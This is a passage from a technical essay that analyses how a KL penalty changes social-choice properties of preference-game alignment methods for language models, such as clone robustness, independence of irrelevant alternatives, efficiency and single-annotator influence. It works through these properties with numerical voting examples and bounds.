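That is reassuring about typical cases, but it is not a guarantee. Halpern and colleagues observe that adding an approximate clone can change the maximal lottery, however close the approximation is. An example from an impossibility proof by Delemazure shows how. Suppose 101 people vote on responses A, B and C. Fifty rank them A, B, C, another fifty rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. All but one voter put A and B next to each other, so the two are nearly clones. A beats both rivals by 51 to 50, so the maximal lottery gives it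 probability one. Without A, C beats B by 51 to 50, and its probability rises from zero to one. With more voters, the near-clones can be arbitrarily close to exact clones. Delemazure proves that every rule that chooses a set of winners and follows the majority when there are two options has this problem.

The KL penalty makes the jump smaller if the reference policy splits its probability between near-duplicates. Suppose C has a reference probability of one half. B has the other half when A is absent, and A and B have a quarter each when A is present.

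| | C against B alone | C against A and B |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 100% | 0% |
| τ = 0.008 | 65% | 46% |
| τ = 0.1 | 51% | 50% |

A general bound follows from two steps. The first adds an exact, tied duplicate that splits the original's reference probability with it, which changes nothing outside the component. The second adjusts the duplicate's margins, each by at most ε, to match those of the real near-duplicate. No response's expected margin against the old equilibrium changes by more than ε, so its exponent in the fixed-point equation changes by at most ε/(2τ). The earlier bound for two electorates with different margins therefore applies with s at most 2ε. The total variation distance between the two equilibria is at most ε/(4τ), and no response outside the pair can gain or lose more probability than that.

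In the example, A's margin over C is 1/101 and B's is −1/101, so ε is about 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the bound allows a change of five percentage points, and C's probability changes by about one point. At τ = 0.008 the bound allows 62 points, and the actual change is 19.

This protection is narrow. If a share α of voters don't rank two responses next to each other, the two responses' margins against a third can differ by up to 2α, because each of those voters may rank the third response between them. To keep the change below five points at τ = 0.1, α has to be at most 1%, and the two responses must also nearly tie with each other. At the value of τ that Munos and colleagues chose, α would have to be below 0.1%. Two paraphrases might meet that standard if they differ by a synonym, but probably wouldn't if one is twice as long as the other. The bound is also useless if the reference policy resets to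 uniform, because a near-duplicate then takes as much reference probability as an unrelated response, however small ε is.

### Reference policies that allow for duplicates

A developer who wants the convenience of the second reading without its sensitivity to duplicates has to give duplicates less weight. This requires a way to identify them, and researchers have tried comparing the responses' texts and comparing their payoffs.

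Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use the texts of responses to limit the effect of near-duplicates on reward learning. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close to an existing one barely changes the rewards. The standard method, which fits Bradley–Terry scores with a penalty on large scores, is not robust because it follows the Borda score, an average in which each duplicate counts. They propose representing each response as an embedding, a point in space that numerically summarizes its text, and weighting it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. In their example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth is added close to the third, it gets a weight of 0.395 and the third's weight falls to 0.025, so their combined weight is 0.42, compared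 with 0.375 for the third alone before. They prove that reward learning with these weights is robust, assuming that annotators value nearby responses similarly.

Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the data changed the topic with the highest reward under standard reward learning from romance to art. The weighted method gave roughly the same rewards with and without them. They present this as an illustration and don't claim to know how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

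The same weights could serve as the reference policy of a preference game. They are positive and don't depend on the votes, so the argument about purple applies to them. The embedding fixes whether purple is closer to red or to blue, and the weights will be wrong for an electorate that disagrees. Similarly, Halpern and colleagues note that the reward-learning theorem's guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance and space of responses. Language poses a further problem because most points in an embedding space probably correspond to no sensible text, and a response on the edge of a large empty region would get a large weight.

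Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the payoffs instead. They rank language models with a three-player game in which one player picks a prompt and the other two pick models to answer it. To select one of the game's possibly many equilibria, they start with a strong KL penalty toward a target policy and gradually weaken it. They show that with a uniform target, the starting point depends on duplicates. If an option appears b times next to a single rival, its copies start with a combined probability of b/(1 + b). They therefore replace ordinary entropy with *affinity entropy*, which accounts for how similar two options' payoffs are. Their target is the policy that maximizes affinity entropy, and this policy gives each set of exact duplicates the same total probability.

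One experiment tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 models by adding copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra copies, Gemini dropped well down the ranking under Elo, the chess-style rating that many leaderboards use. Under the equilibrium ratings, it stayed first even with 500 extra copies. Selecting the equilibrium with ordinary entropy instead let the copies change the ranking. There is no guarantee for near-duplicates, but they changed the rankings only gradually.

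In a preference game the payoffs are the votes, so a target of this kind depends on the votes and thereby avoids the impossibility argument. But population consistency would no longer be guaranteed, because it relied on two groups sharing a reference policy, and groups with different votes would now generally have different ones. The method also recognizes only some clones. Brandl and Brandt point out that the members of a component can have different payoffs, because one may beat another. The two wordings of red that split people 90–10 would therefore count as different options, at least to some degree.

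### Methods without a reference policy

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid entropy in *Deviation Ratings*, explaining that selecting the highest-entropy equilibrium spreads probability differently once a clone enters the game. Their method calculates how much a player would gain by switching from an equilibrium to each option. It selects the equilibria that minimize the largest gain, fixes the options that reach this maximum, and repeats the step for the rest. Duplicating an option adds a term to the entropy sum but doesn't change the largest gain. The resulting ratings are unique and unaffected by exact clones in games with any number of players. But several equilibria can share the same ratings, so the ratings alone don't determine how often a language model should give each response.

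A maximal lottery can change sharply when the mix of voters changes a little. With the margins in an example from *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026), the leading model's probability falls from 100% to about 50% as the share of English-language voters drops just below one half. The paper proposes a *robust lottery*, which maximizes the worst expected margin over a set of plausible margin matrices, such as all possible mixtures of several groups. On votes from LMArena, the ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery mixed four models and had a higher win rate in its worst language group.

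Khalaf and colleagues prove that robust lotteries are invariant to *weaker clones*, meaning variants that do no better than the original against any opponent. The penalized equilibrium is not, since adding the clumsy wording of red, a weaker clone of the better one, raised blue from 73% to 75%. In the vote of 101 people, B is a weaker clone of A, so adding B to a vote between A and C doesn't change the robust lottery. The guarantee doesn't cover adding A to a vote between B and C, because A does slightly better than B. If the set of plausible matrices contains only the actual votes, the robust lottery is the maximal lottery, and adding A still drops C from certainty to zero. The ε/(4τ) bound for the penalized equilibrium applies whether A or B is added, as long as A and B share their reference probability.

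## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Cloning consistency covers responses that duplicate others. Independence of irrelevant alternatives extends the idea to any third response. It requires, roughly, that the choice between two responses, such as "red" and "blue", not depend on a third, such as "green".

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* is the one study that directly examines how the penalty affects whether such axioms hold. According to its abstract, regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, but the Borda rule behind standard RLHF fails key axioms even with a penalty. The paper concludes that developers should prefer algorithms designed to find the von Neumann winner.

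Ma and colleagues credit Ezgi Korkmaz with positive results on independence of irrelevant alternatives, population consistency, a regularized Pareto property and approximate strategyproofness. The 2026 ICML paper they cite has a different title, *The axiomatic value of regularization in AI alignment from human preferences*, but the subject and conference match, so it is probably the same paper.

The abstract doesn't name the axioms, and Ma and colleagues list them without definitions. The lack of a definition hardly matters for population consistency, but "independence of irrelevant alternatives" has several definitions, and the penalized equilibrium satisfies only some of them.

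### Comparing two policies

Arrow's axiom makes the choice between two options depend only on how people rank those two, and in a preference game the options are policies. With the penalty, as Halpern and colleagues write it, policy π beats policy π′ if

P(π,π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ) > 1/2.

The first term uses only votes between a response that π can produce and one that π′ can produce. The other two terms use no votes. So if two electorates agree on those pairs, they rank the two policies the same way, whatever they think of other responses. Arrow's independence therefore holds for every τ and μ. It holds even if a third response is removed and μ is rescaled to sum to one, because both divergences then fall by the same amount.

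The result does depend on the reference policy μ. In the colour cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, two thirds of people prefer green to red. But if μ gives red 80% and green 10%, "always red" gets a payoff of 1/3 + 2.08τ against "always green", and wins once τ exceeds 0.08. Votes about blue don't affect this.

Arrow proved that a rule with this kind of independence cannot always produce a transitive ranking of three or more options, unless it sometimes contradicts a unanimous preference or always follows a single voter. The theorem does not rule out the penalized comparison, because that comparison can cycle. With a uniform reference policy, "always red", "always blue" and "always green" have equal penalties, so each still beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

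The penalty guarantees that one policy, the equilibrium π, beats every other. Since π is the only best reply to itself, any other policy gets less than one half against it. A maximal lottery may merely tie with other policies, as it does with every policy in the colour cycle. If a developer's list of candidate policies includes π, π still wins after any of the others are deleted.

All this assumes that people's preference between two responses doesn't depend on what else they see. Annotators who rank several responses at once may judge red against blue differently when green is on the screen. Ma and colleagues allow for this by estimating the margin separately for each list that contains the pair, then combining the estimates with weights the user can choose.

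### The ratio between two responses

Duncan Luce's 1959 version of the axiom requires that the ratio between two options' probabilities never depend on the other options, the property that causes the bus problem in the logit model. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, adapts it to AI agents by requiring the ratio to depend only on the difference between the two options' values. If there are at least three options and better options must be more likely, only an exponential formula meets this requirement. This is because the probability ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so adding value differences must multiply the ratios.

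The best reply to a fixed opponent has this exponential form, with μ as an additional weight, so it satisfies Luce's independence. At equilibrium, however, the opponent is π itself, and the value of a response depends on every response that π can produce. Subtracting the logarithms of the fixed-point equations for responses y and z gives

log(π(y)/π(z)) = log(μ(y)/μ(z)) + [M(y,z) + Σ π(x) C(x)]/2τ,

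where the sum runs over all other responses x, and

C(x) = M(y,x) + M(x,z) + M(z,y)

adds up the margins around the loop from y to x to z and back to y. If every such loop adds up to zero, third responses have no effect on the ratio. This happens when each response has a score and every margin is the difference between two scores.

Few votes will satisfy that condition exactly, and even preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly generally don't. In the example from Munos and colleagues with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, the margins are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.33, so the sum around the loop is 0.64 + 0.33 − 0.80 = 0.17. RLHF with a fixed reward model does satisfy Luce's independence, because each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of its own score.

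Third responses together can shift the log ratio of y to z by at most their combined probability divided by 2τ. This bound holds because C(x) lies between −1 and 1. A voter with a strict ranking contributes either 1 or −1 to the loop, since a contribution of 3 or −3 would require a cycle in that voter's ranking.

The colour cycle reaches this limit. With an even reference policy, red and blue are equally likely at every τ when green is available. Without green, red is 5.3 times as likely as blue at τ = 0.1 and about a billion times as likely at τ = 0.008. A weaker penalty makes the violation worse here because it brings the rule closer to the maximal lottery.

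It is debatable whether this is a defect. Pitis finds the axiom compelling when options are independent, but says it fails when they are similar or correlated, as with the two buses. The axiom is also doubtful when preferences form a cycle. Green beats red and loses to blue, so when green is available there is good reason to say red less often and blue more often, and it seems odd to call green irrelevant.

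### Removing a response that loses

A weaker requirement is that removing a losing response should not change the outcome. If a losing response is one with zero probability, this is half of agenda consistency, which maximal lotteries satisfy. The old lottery is still available after the removal, and none of the remaining responses beats it.

Under a KL penalty no response has zero probability, so this version of the axiom never applies. The other half of agenda consistency applies only when the same lottery is chosen from two different menus. This can't happen either, because the lottery chosen from each menu gives positive probability to every response on that menu and to no others. The penalized equilibrium therefore satisfies agenda consistency only vacuously.

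For a real test, "losing" has to refer to the votes. In the earlier vote of 100 people over c, d and e, a majority prefers c to d, and e loses to both. With an even reference policy, removing e has these effects:

| τ | probability of e | ratio of c to d with e | ratio of c to d without e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| 0.180 | 11% | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 121 | 148 |

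When τ is above 0.180, d is more likely than c if e is on the list and less likely if it isn't. So removing e, which nobody ranks first and which loses to both c and d, reverses their order. Arrow's independence still holds in the same vote. At τ = 1, "always c" beats "always d" by 55 to 45 with or without e, even though the equilibrium produces d more often than c when e is on the list.

Removing the alternative e can change the equilibrium because the equilibrium policy π gives e some probability. Once e is removed, π is no longer available, nor is any other policy that uses e, and a different policy becomes the equilibrium.

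The change is small if the removed response was rare. Let q be its probability under π, and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The rescaled policy solves the fixed-point equation for the shorter list, except that the expected margins still include comparisons with the removed response. By the limit on loops, these comparisons change the difference between any two expected margins by at most 2q. By the same argument as for two groups of voters, the total variation distance between the rescaled policy and the new equilibrium is then at most q/(4τ).

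At τ = 1, removing e changes the split between c and d by three percentage points, within the bound of seven. The bound also covers the removal of several responses at once, with q as their combined probability, which is useful to a developer who computes the equilibrium on a shortlist. At τ = 0.008, leaving out responses with a combined equilibrium probability of 0.1% changes the others' shares by at most about three points. Leaving out 1% could change them by up to 31 points, so with a weak penalty the shortlist has to be nearly complete.

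### Adding a response

The opposite test is to add a response and see what happens to the others. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, call a rule *regular* if adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. They study votes in which options arrive one at a time and a committee can only keep its current choice or switch to the new one. Under a regular rule, each arrival only moves probability from the existing options to the new one, so the committee can always match the probabilities the rule would give if all the options so far had been there from the start. Random dictatorship is regular because a new option can only take voters' first places away from the others.

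Ghasemi and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are not regular, using an example in which adding a third option raises the second option's probability from zero to one third. The same happens to blue in the colour cycle when green is added to red and blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue has changed. So the rule already fails this test without the KL penalty.

The penalized equilibrium also fails, though by less. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, adding green raises blue's probability from 16% to 33%. In this vote, the failure occurs whenever τ is below 0.24. Above that, blue already has more than a third of the probability before green is added, so its probability falls. A lopsided reference policy can make the relative increase much larger. If μ gives red 80% and blue and green 10% each, blue's probability rises from 0.4% to 13% at τ = 0.05.

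Maura-Rivero and colleagues list robustness to irrelevant alternatives among the advantages of maximal lotteries, and report experiments that support it. The claim holds for responses that the maximal lottery never picks, but not for a new response that creates a cycle, with or without the KL penalty. RLHF with a fixed reward model is regular, meaning that adding a response never makes an existing one more likely, because the new response only adds a term to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is guaranteed only if the reward model doesn't change when the new response enters the data.

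### The Borda rule with a penalty

In practice, new responses change the reward model because it ranks responses by their Borda scores. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes that RLHF succeeds in practice even though its reward-modelling step fails nearly all the basic axioms of social choice, including Condorcet consistency.

Borda scoring still violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives when a KL penalty is added. In the five-person vote, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. With a uniform reference policy, and counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie, red has a Borda score of 0.63 and blue 0.57. If the first two people move green to the bottom, nobody's order of red and blue changes, but blue's score rises to 0.70 while red's stays at 0.63. The policies "always red" and "always blue" have equal penalties because the reference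 policy is uniform, so the penalized Borda comparison switches from red to blue at every τ. The penalized preference comparison favours blue by three to two in both cases.

Removing green from the original five-person vote has a similar effect. The table compares the penalized equilibrium with a rule that maximizes the average Borda score minus τ times the KL divergence. The two rules give the same result on the two-colour list.

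| τ | equilibrium with green: blue, red | Borda with green: blue, red | either rule without green: blue, red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36%, 37% | 35%, 38% | 52%, 48% |
| 0.1 | 64%, 31% | 33%, 65% | 73%, 27% |
| 0.008 | over 99.9%, under 0.1% | under 0.1%, over 99.9% | over 99.9%, under 0.1% |

Removing green reverses the Borda rule's order of red and blue at every τ, and the reversal is more complete when the penalty is weaker. It reverses the equilibrium's order only when τ is above 0.43. At the weak penalties that Munos and colleagues used, the two rules choose opposite colours, and removing green changes only the Borda rule's choice. At τ = 1 the two rules behave almost identically, as expected from the Borda limit.

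Defenders of the Borda rule can reply that Arrow's axiom discards useful information. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, teaches the rule together with a modified independence axiom. In the version proposed by the economist Eric Maskin, the collective ranking of two options can also depend on how many other options each voter places between them, which may indicate how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. The Borda rule satisfies this axiom. In the example above, the two voters who moved green took it out from between red and blue, so the modified axiom allows the switch. But this defence is weaker for language models, because the number of responses between two others depends partly on which responses the developer happened to sample.

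### Which independence Korkmaz's result concerns

These tests narrow down what the ICML result can mean. If the theorem covers all votes, it can't include Luce's independence, which fails in the colour cycle at every τ, or the condition that removing a majority loser never changes the order of the other responses. Agenda consistency holds vacuously for both the penalized equilibrium and the penalized Borda rule, because both give every response positive probability, so it can't distinguish them. Arrow's independence for policies holds for the penalized equilibrium's comparison but fails for Borda's, so it is the most likely reading, assuming that independence is among the axioms the regularized Borda rule fails.

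On that reading, the result is consistent with all the failures above, but it isn't an improvement that comes from the penalty. When τ is zero, the comparison of two policies still uses only the votes between their responses, so the maximal lottery's comparison satisfies the axiom too. The improvement the abstract reports would have to come from other axioms, possibly reinforcement, the stronger form of population consistency, which the equilibrium satisfies because it is unique. The theorem also wouldn't help a developer who wants to block a single response after training, because retraining without that response can change the relative probabilities of all the others. The q/(4τ) bound is the only general limit on that change.

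## Efficiency and the influence of a single annotator

A maximal lottery never produces a response if everyone prefers some other response to it. This property is an axiom called ex post efficiency. The penalized equilibrium violates it at every τ above zero, because every response keeps some probability. In the five-person vote, everyone prefers red to green, but with an even reference policy green still has a probability of 27% at τ = 1 and 5% at τ = 0.1.

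### When everyone agrees

The penalized equilibrium does guarantee something weaker. Suppose everyone prefers response a to response b, so that M(a,b) = 1. If each person's preferences form a ranking, anyone who prefers b to a third response x also prefers a to x, and therefore M(a,x) ≥ M(b,x). The difference between the expected margins of a and b is

(Mπ)(a) − (Mπ)(b) = π(a) + π(b) + Σ π(x)[M(a,x) − M(b,x)],

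where the sum runs over all other responses and is at least zero. By the lift identity,

lift(a)/lift(b) ≥ exp((π(a) + π(b))/2τ).

So the odds of a over b are always higher than under the reference policy, and if μ gives a at least as much probability as b, a ends up more likely than b. Kim and colleagues use a weaker version of the efficiency axiom, which only requires the policy to favour a response that everyone prefers. The penalized equilibrium satisfies that version when the reference policy is uniform, but not in general. Suppose a and b are the only responses, everyone prefers a, a has probability 0.001 under μ, and τ = 0.1. The odds of a rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, but its probability reaches only 13%, so the model still gives b 87% of the time. τ would have to fall to about 0.043 for a to reach 99%.

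The inequality also limits b's probability. Write s for π(a) + π(b). Then π(b) is at most s exp(−s/2τ) μ(b)/μ(a), and since s exp(−s/2τ) never exceeds 2τ/e,

π(b) ≤ 0.74 τ μ(b)/μ(a).

If a and b start out equally likely, b gets at most 7.4% at τ = 0.1 and 0.6% at τ = 0.008. Efficiency therefore returns as the penalty approaches zero, though slowly if μ makes b much more likely than a.

The guarantee about lifts is weak when both responses are rare. In the five-person vote, red is six times as likely as green at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.008, blue has almost all the probability, and the probabilities of red and green are both below four in a million and within 0.1% of each other.

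The equilibrium π is efficient if the comparison includes the KL penalty. Suppose every annotator found another policy π′ at least as good as π after subtracting the two policies' KL penalties. Then π′ would average at least one half against π, but π is the only best reply to itself, so π′ must get less than one half. In the example above, "always a" wins 94% of comparisons with the equilibrium, but the penalties cut its payoff to 0.30. This may be the regularized form of Pareto optimality that Ma and colleagues credit to Korkmaz. It seems a weak form of efficiency to me, because the KL term reflects the developer's caution and not anything the annotators want.

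### Average welfare

Ex post efficiency doesn't say what to do when people disagree, but the welfare guarantee of Gölz and colleagues covers that case too. They call the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method achieves its *distortion*. Their limit of about β/2 for Nash learning, where β measures how reliably people pick the better response, is in full

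(β/2)(1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β)),

which is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. With the penalty, it applies only against rival policies that are no further from μ than the equilibrium is.

The proof needs only one fact about how people choose. A person with utilities u(y) and u(z) prefers y with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). This curve is steepest when the utilities are equal and flattens as the gap grows. As a result, the probability exceeds one half by at most

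(β/4) u(y) − (σ(β) − 1/2) u(z).

Let y be drawn from the equilibrium and z from a rival policy no further from μ. No such rival beats the equilibrium, so the average of this expression over people and responses can't be negative. The rival's average utility is therefore at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) times the equilibrium's, and this ratio is the bound above.

Halpern and colleagues justify the restriction on rivals by noting that the penalty keeps the learned policy near the reference policy, so the fair comparison is with policies at least as close to the reference. But a policy can do well in this comparison and still have low average utility. Suppose everyone has utility 1 for a and 0 for b, with β = 5, μ(a) = 0.001 and τ = 0.1. The equilibrium produces a 12% of the time, so its average utility is 0.12, about an eighth of what "always a" would achieve. Yet every policy that produces a more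 often is further from μ, so the equilibrium is the best policy in the permitted comparison and its ratio is 1. If μ(a) is one in a million, "always a" has about 7,200 times the average utility of the equilibrium, and the ratio is still 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't help in choosing τ, because a stronger penalty also removes better policies from the comparison.

The guarantee also doesn't protect minorities, since a high average can leave some people with nothing. The method can't recover how strongly people feel, either. To prove that no method does better, Gölz and colleagues describe a small minority with utility 1 for a single response and 0 for the rest, and a majority that mildly prefers everything else. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits evenly. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, by exactly the factor above, but the comparisons don't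 show this. All margins are zero, so the penalized equilibrium is μ.

The guarantee is still worth having, because RLHF can do much worse. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which annotators nearly always compare a or b with a third response, c. Most people like c best and get a little utility from a and none from b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority gives b slightly more wins and so a higher reward. If the reference policy hardly ever produces c and splits the remaining probability evenly between a and b, a KL budget of 0.69 nats lets RLHF put nearly all its probability on b, even though a's average utility is higher by a factor exponential in β. Nash learning compares a with b directly. The example only works if the comparisons come from a very different distribution than the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how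 badly RLHF can do when the two distributions match.

### How far one vote can move the policy

The bound for two groups of voters also limits the influence of a single annotator. Let π be the equilibrium for margins M and π′ the equilibrium for margins M′, with the same μ and τ, and let d be the total absolute difference between the policies, Σ |π(y) − π′(y)|. Subtracting the two fixed-point equations and applying Pinsker's inequality, as for the two groups, gives

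d ≤ max |((M − M′)π)(y)| / 2τ.

If n annotators each judge every pair, one of them can change each margin by at most 2/n, and so can move the equilibrium by at most 1/(nτ). For 1,000 annotators and τ = 0.05, this bound is 0.02. Since some responses lose whatever probability the others gain, no response's probability can change by more than half of that, or one percentage point.

One vote can completely reverse a maximal lottery when the result is nearly tied. If blue beats red by 501 votes to 500, the maximal lottery is "always blue", and one changed vote makes it "always red". Under the KL penalty, with an even reference policy and τ = 0.05, the same vote changes blue's probability by half a percentage point. The penalized equilibrium also responds to single votes when the result isn't close. If blue wins by 600 to 400, one changed vote moves blue's probability by about 0.2 percentage points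 but has no effect on the maximal lottery.

In practice, n is the number of people whose judgments determine the margins for a particular prompt, and this number may be small. If only ten annotators compare two responses, one of them can change that margin by 0.2. The effect on the policy depends on how probable the two responses are, because the bound weights each change in a margin by the opponent's probability. If both responses have a probability of 1% and τ = 0.05, the annotator can move the equilibrium by at most 0.02, which is also the limit when one full ballot among 1,000 changes. A preference model generalizes from each judgment to many other responses and prompts. The bound applies to the margins the model produces, but it does not limit how much one annotator can change those margins.

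The penalty also reduces the effect of estimation errors. Suppose the developer solves the game with estimated margins, and let e be the largest resulting error in any response's expected margin against the chosen policy. Without a penalty, another policy may beat the chosen one by up to e. In the penalized game, no other policy's margin, net of the penalties, exceeds e²/4τ. With e = 0.04 and τ = 0.05, these limits are 0.04 and 0.008. Lee and colleagues prove a quadratic bound of this kind for a broad class of penalties and obtain only a linear one without a penalty. The quadratic bound is lower only when τ is above e/4, which is 0.01 here, so it would not help at the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues chose.

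### Gains from misreporting

An annotator with little influence has little to gain from lying. If the annotator's favourite response has utility 1 and the least favourite has utility 0, a false ballot can raise the annotator's expected utility by at most half the total absolute difference, or 1/(2nτ). *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) defines a rule as ε-approximately strategyproof if no one can gain more than a share ε of the largest possible gain by misreporting. The penalized equilibrium meets this definition with ε = 1/(2nτ), which is 0.01 for 1,000 annotators at τ = 0.05 and 0.06 at τ = 0.008.

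Small gains remain, and they can add up when people coordinate. Take 3,000 voters, a thousand each with the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla, and an even reference policy. Ana's true order is red, blue, green, and suppose the three colours are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to everyone who shares it. These are the gains in expected utility from falsely moving blue to the top:

| | one voter does it | all thousand do it |
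|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.13 |
| τ = 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| no penalty | 0.0004 | 0.27 |

At τ = 0.05, one voter's false ballot makes both red and blue more likely, so it benefits anyone with Ana's ranking, no matter how little they value blue. A group's limit is the individual limit times the number of members, and for a third of the electorate it exceeds 1 at both values of τ.

In their film-ranking experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how much people who shared a favourite film raised its probability by misreporting their preferences. The average gain was 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under unpenalized Nash learning and 0.0009 under Kim and colleagues' own rule at β = 1. They also propose an axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, which caps the probability that a group can obtain for its favourite by misreporting. The cap reaches 100% only if the group is the whole electorate.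 Maximal lotteries violate the axiom, and the penalized equilibrium satisfies it only because every response keeps a nonzero probability.

### What a limit on influence costs

Differential privacy, a standard from data protection, limits influence in relative terms. A rule is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than exp(ε). *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL penalty can provide differential privacy without added noise, under assumptions about how well the data cover the possible responses. The penalized RLHF policy has the same exponential form as a standard privacy method, apart from the factor μ.

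Their result concerns learned rewards, but a similar one holds for the preference game when the margins are exact vote shares. A changed ballot affects a response's expected margin directly, by at most 2/n, and indirectly by moving the opponent's policy, which adds at most 1/(nτ). Putting both into the fixed-point equation gives

ε ≤ 2/(nτ) + 1/(nτ²).

With 1,000 voters, one ballot can change a response's probability by at most 13% of its value at τ = 0.1 and by at most 55% at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.008, the bound on ε is about 16, which is too large to offer meaningful protection.

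*Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) proves that every ε-differentially private rule is approximately strategyproof, but that none satisfies exact Pareto efficiency or the exact Condorcet criterion. To see why efficiency fails, suppose everyone prefers a to b, so an efficient rule must give b probability zero. Then change the ballots one at a time until everyone ranks b first. Each change can only multiply b's probability by a finite factor, so it remains zero, although efficiency now requires it to be one. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (2023) shows that even approximate versions of the axioms conflict under differential privacy, because a rule can't be as efficient as possible and also do as well as possible on Condorcet winners or losers.

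A rule can be efficient and still limit one voter's influence, if the limit is on absolute changes in probability. Random dictatorship is ex post efficient, and one of n voters can move it by at most 2/n. Kim and colleagues point out that it can't be computed from pairwise comparisons, because electorates with different first choices can produce the same comparisons. Their own rule needs only comparisons, and it gives probability zero to any response that everyone ranks below another. In the five-person vote, at β = 0, it gives blue 60%, red 40% and green 0%. With k responses, one voter can move the β = 0 version by at most 2k/n, which is small when there are few responses.

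Condorcet consistency has no such escape. A Condorcet-consistent rule must switch from certain blue to certain red when one vote turns 501–500 into 500–501, so any rule that limits a single vote to less than this must sometimes deny a majority its winner. *The same property that limits one annotator's influence also limits a majority's.* With two responses, an even reference policy and 1,000 voters:

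| τ | most that one vote can change a response's probability | majority needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 points | 96–4 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 points | 73–27 |
| 0.008 | 3.1 points | 53.7–46.3 |
| no penalty | 100 points | any |

Halving τ roughly doubles the largest effect of one vote and halves the margin that a majority needs.

Other ways of limiting influence run into the same problem. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) study how large a margin of victory a private version of a voting rule needs to reliably return the true winner. They prove that several common rules, including Condorcet's, need a nontrivial margin. For many of the rules they study, their algorithms come within logarithmic factors of the smallest possible margin.

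Adding annotators makes it easier to limit each person's influence while still following small majorities, because the limit depends on n times τ, while the majority needed depends only on τ. With 10,000 annotators instead of 1,000, a developer could lower τ from 0.05 to 0.005 and keep each person's limit at 0.02. A majority of 52.3%, instead of 73%, would then be enough to give its preferred response 99% probability.

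## Other penalties and algorithms that move the reference policy

Penalties other than KL can also keep a policy close to a reference policy, and some algorithms replace the reference policy during training. Some of the axiom failures described so far are specific to KL. Others occur with any fixed reference policy, and some fade as training continues.

### Why KL never drops a response

Suppose the players pay τΩ(π), where Ω is any convex penalty. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. So the quantity

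(Mπ)(y)/2 − τ × (slope of Ω at y)

has the same value for every response that π uses, and no higher value for any response it leaves out. The slope is the rate at which the penalty grows as π(y) grows. Under KL it is log lift(y) + 1, which falls without limit as π(y) approaches zero. The first sliver of probability for a missing response therefore always pays for itself, however badly the response does in the vote.

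KL is one of the f-divergences, which have the form Σ μ(y) f(lift(y)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The slope is f′(lift(y)). KL uses f(t) = t log t. The chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)², so its slope is 2(lift(y) − 1), which is only −2 when the lift is zero. A response that loses badly enough can therefore end up with zero probability.

To see when a Condorcet winner c gets everything, put all the probability on c. Its margin against itself is zero and its slope is 2(1/μ(c) − 1). A rival y has a margin of −M(c,y) and a slope of −2. The policy is an equilibrium if, for every rival,

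−M(c,y)/2 + 2τ ≤ −2τ(1/μ(c) − 1),

which simplifies to τ ≤ M(c,y)μ(c)/4. *With a chi-squared penalty, a Condorcet winner gets probability exactly one whenever τ is at most mμ(c)/4*, where m is its smallest margin. Some authors put a factor of one half in front of the divergence, which doubles the permitted τ.

The price is a much greater dependence on μ. Under KL, the τ that a winner needs falls with the logarithm of its starting probability, but here it falls in proportion to the probability itself. A 60–40 favourite that starts at 50% becomes certain at τ = 0.025, while one that starts at 1% needs τ = 0.0005. The counterpart of the lift identity explains why. For every response that π uses,

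lift(y) = 1 + χ²(π‖μ) + (Mπ)(y)/4τ,

and π leaves out every response for which the right side is zero or negative. Lift now grows in proportion to 1/τ instead of exponentially. Averaging over μ shows that χ²(π‖μ) is at most 1/(4τ), so no lift exceeds 1 + 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.008, no response can become more than 63.5 times as likely as under the reference policy.

Swapping the arguments of KL has the opposite effect. The penalty KL(μ‖π), which researchers call forward KL, has f(t) = −log t and a slope of −1/lift(y). The average slope over responses from π is −1, and the equilibrium condition becomes

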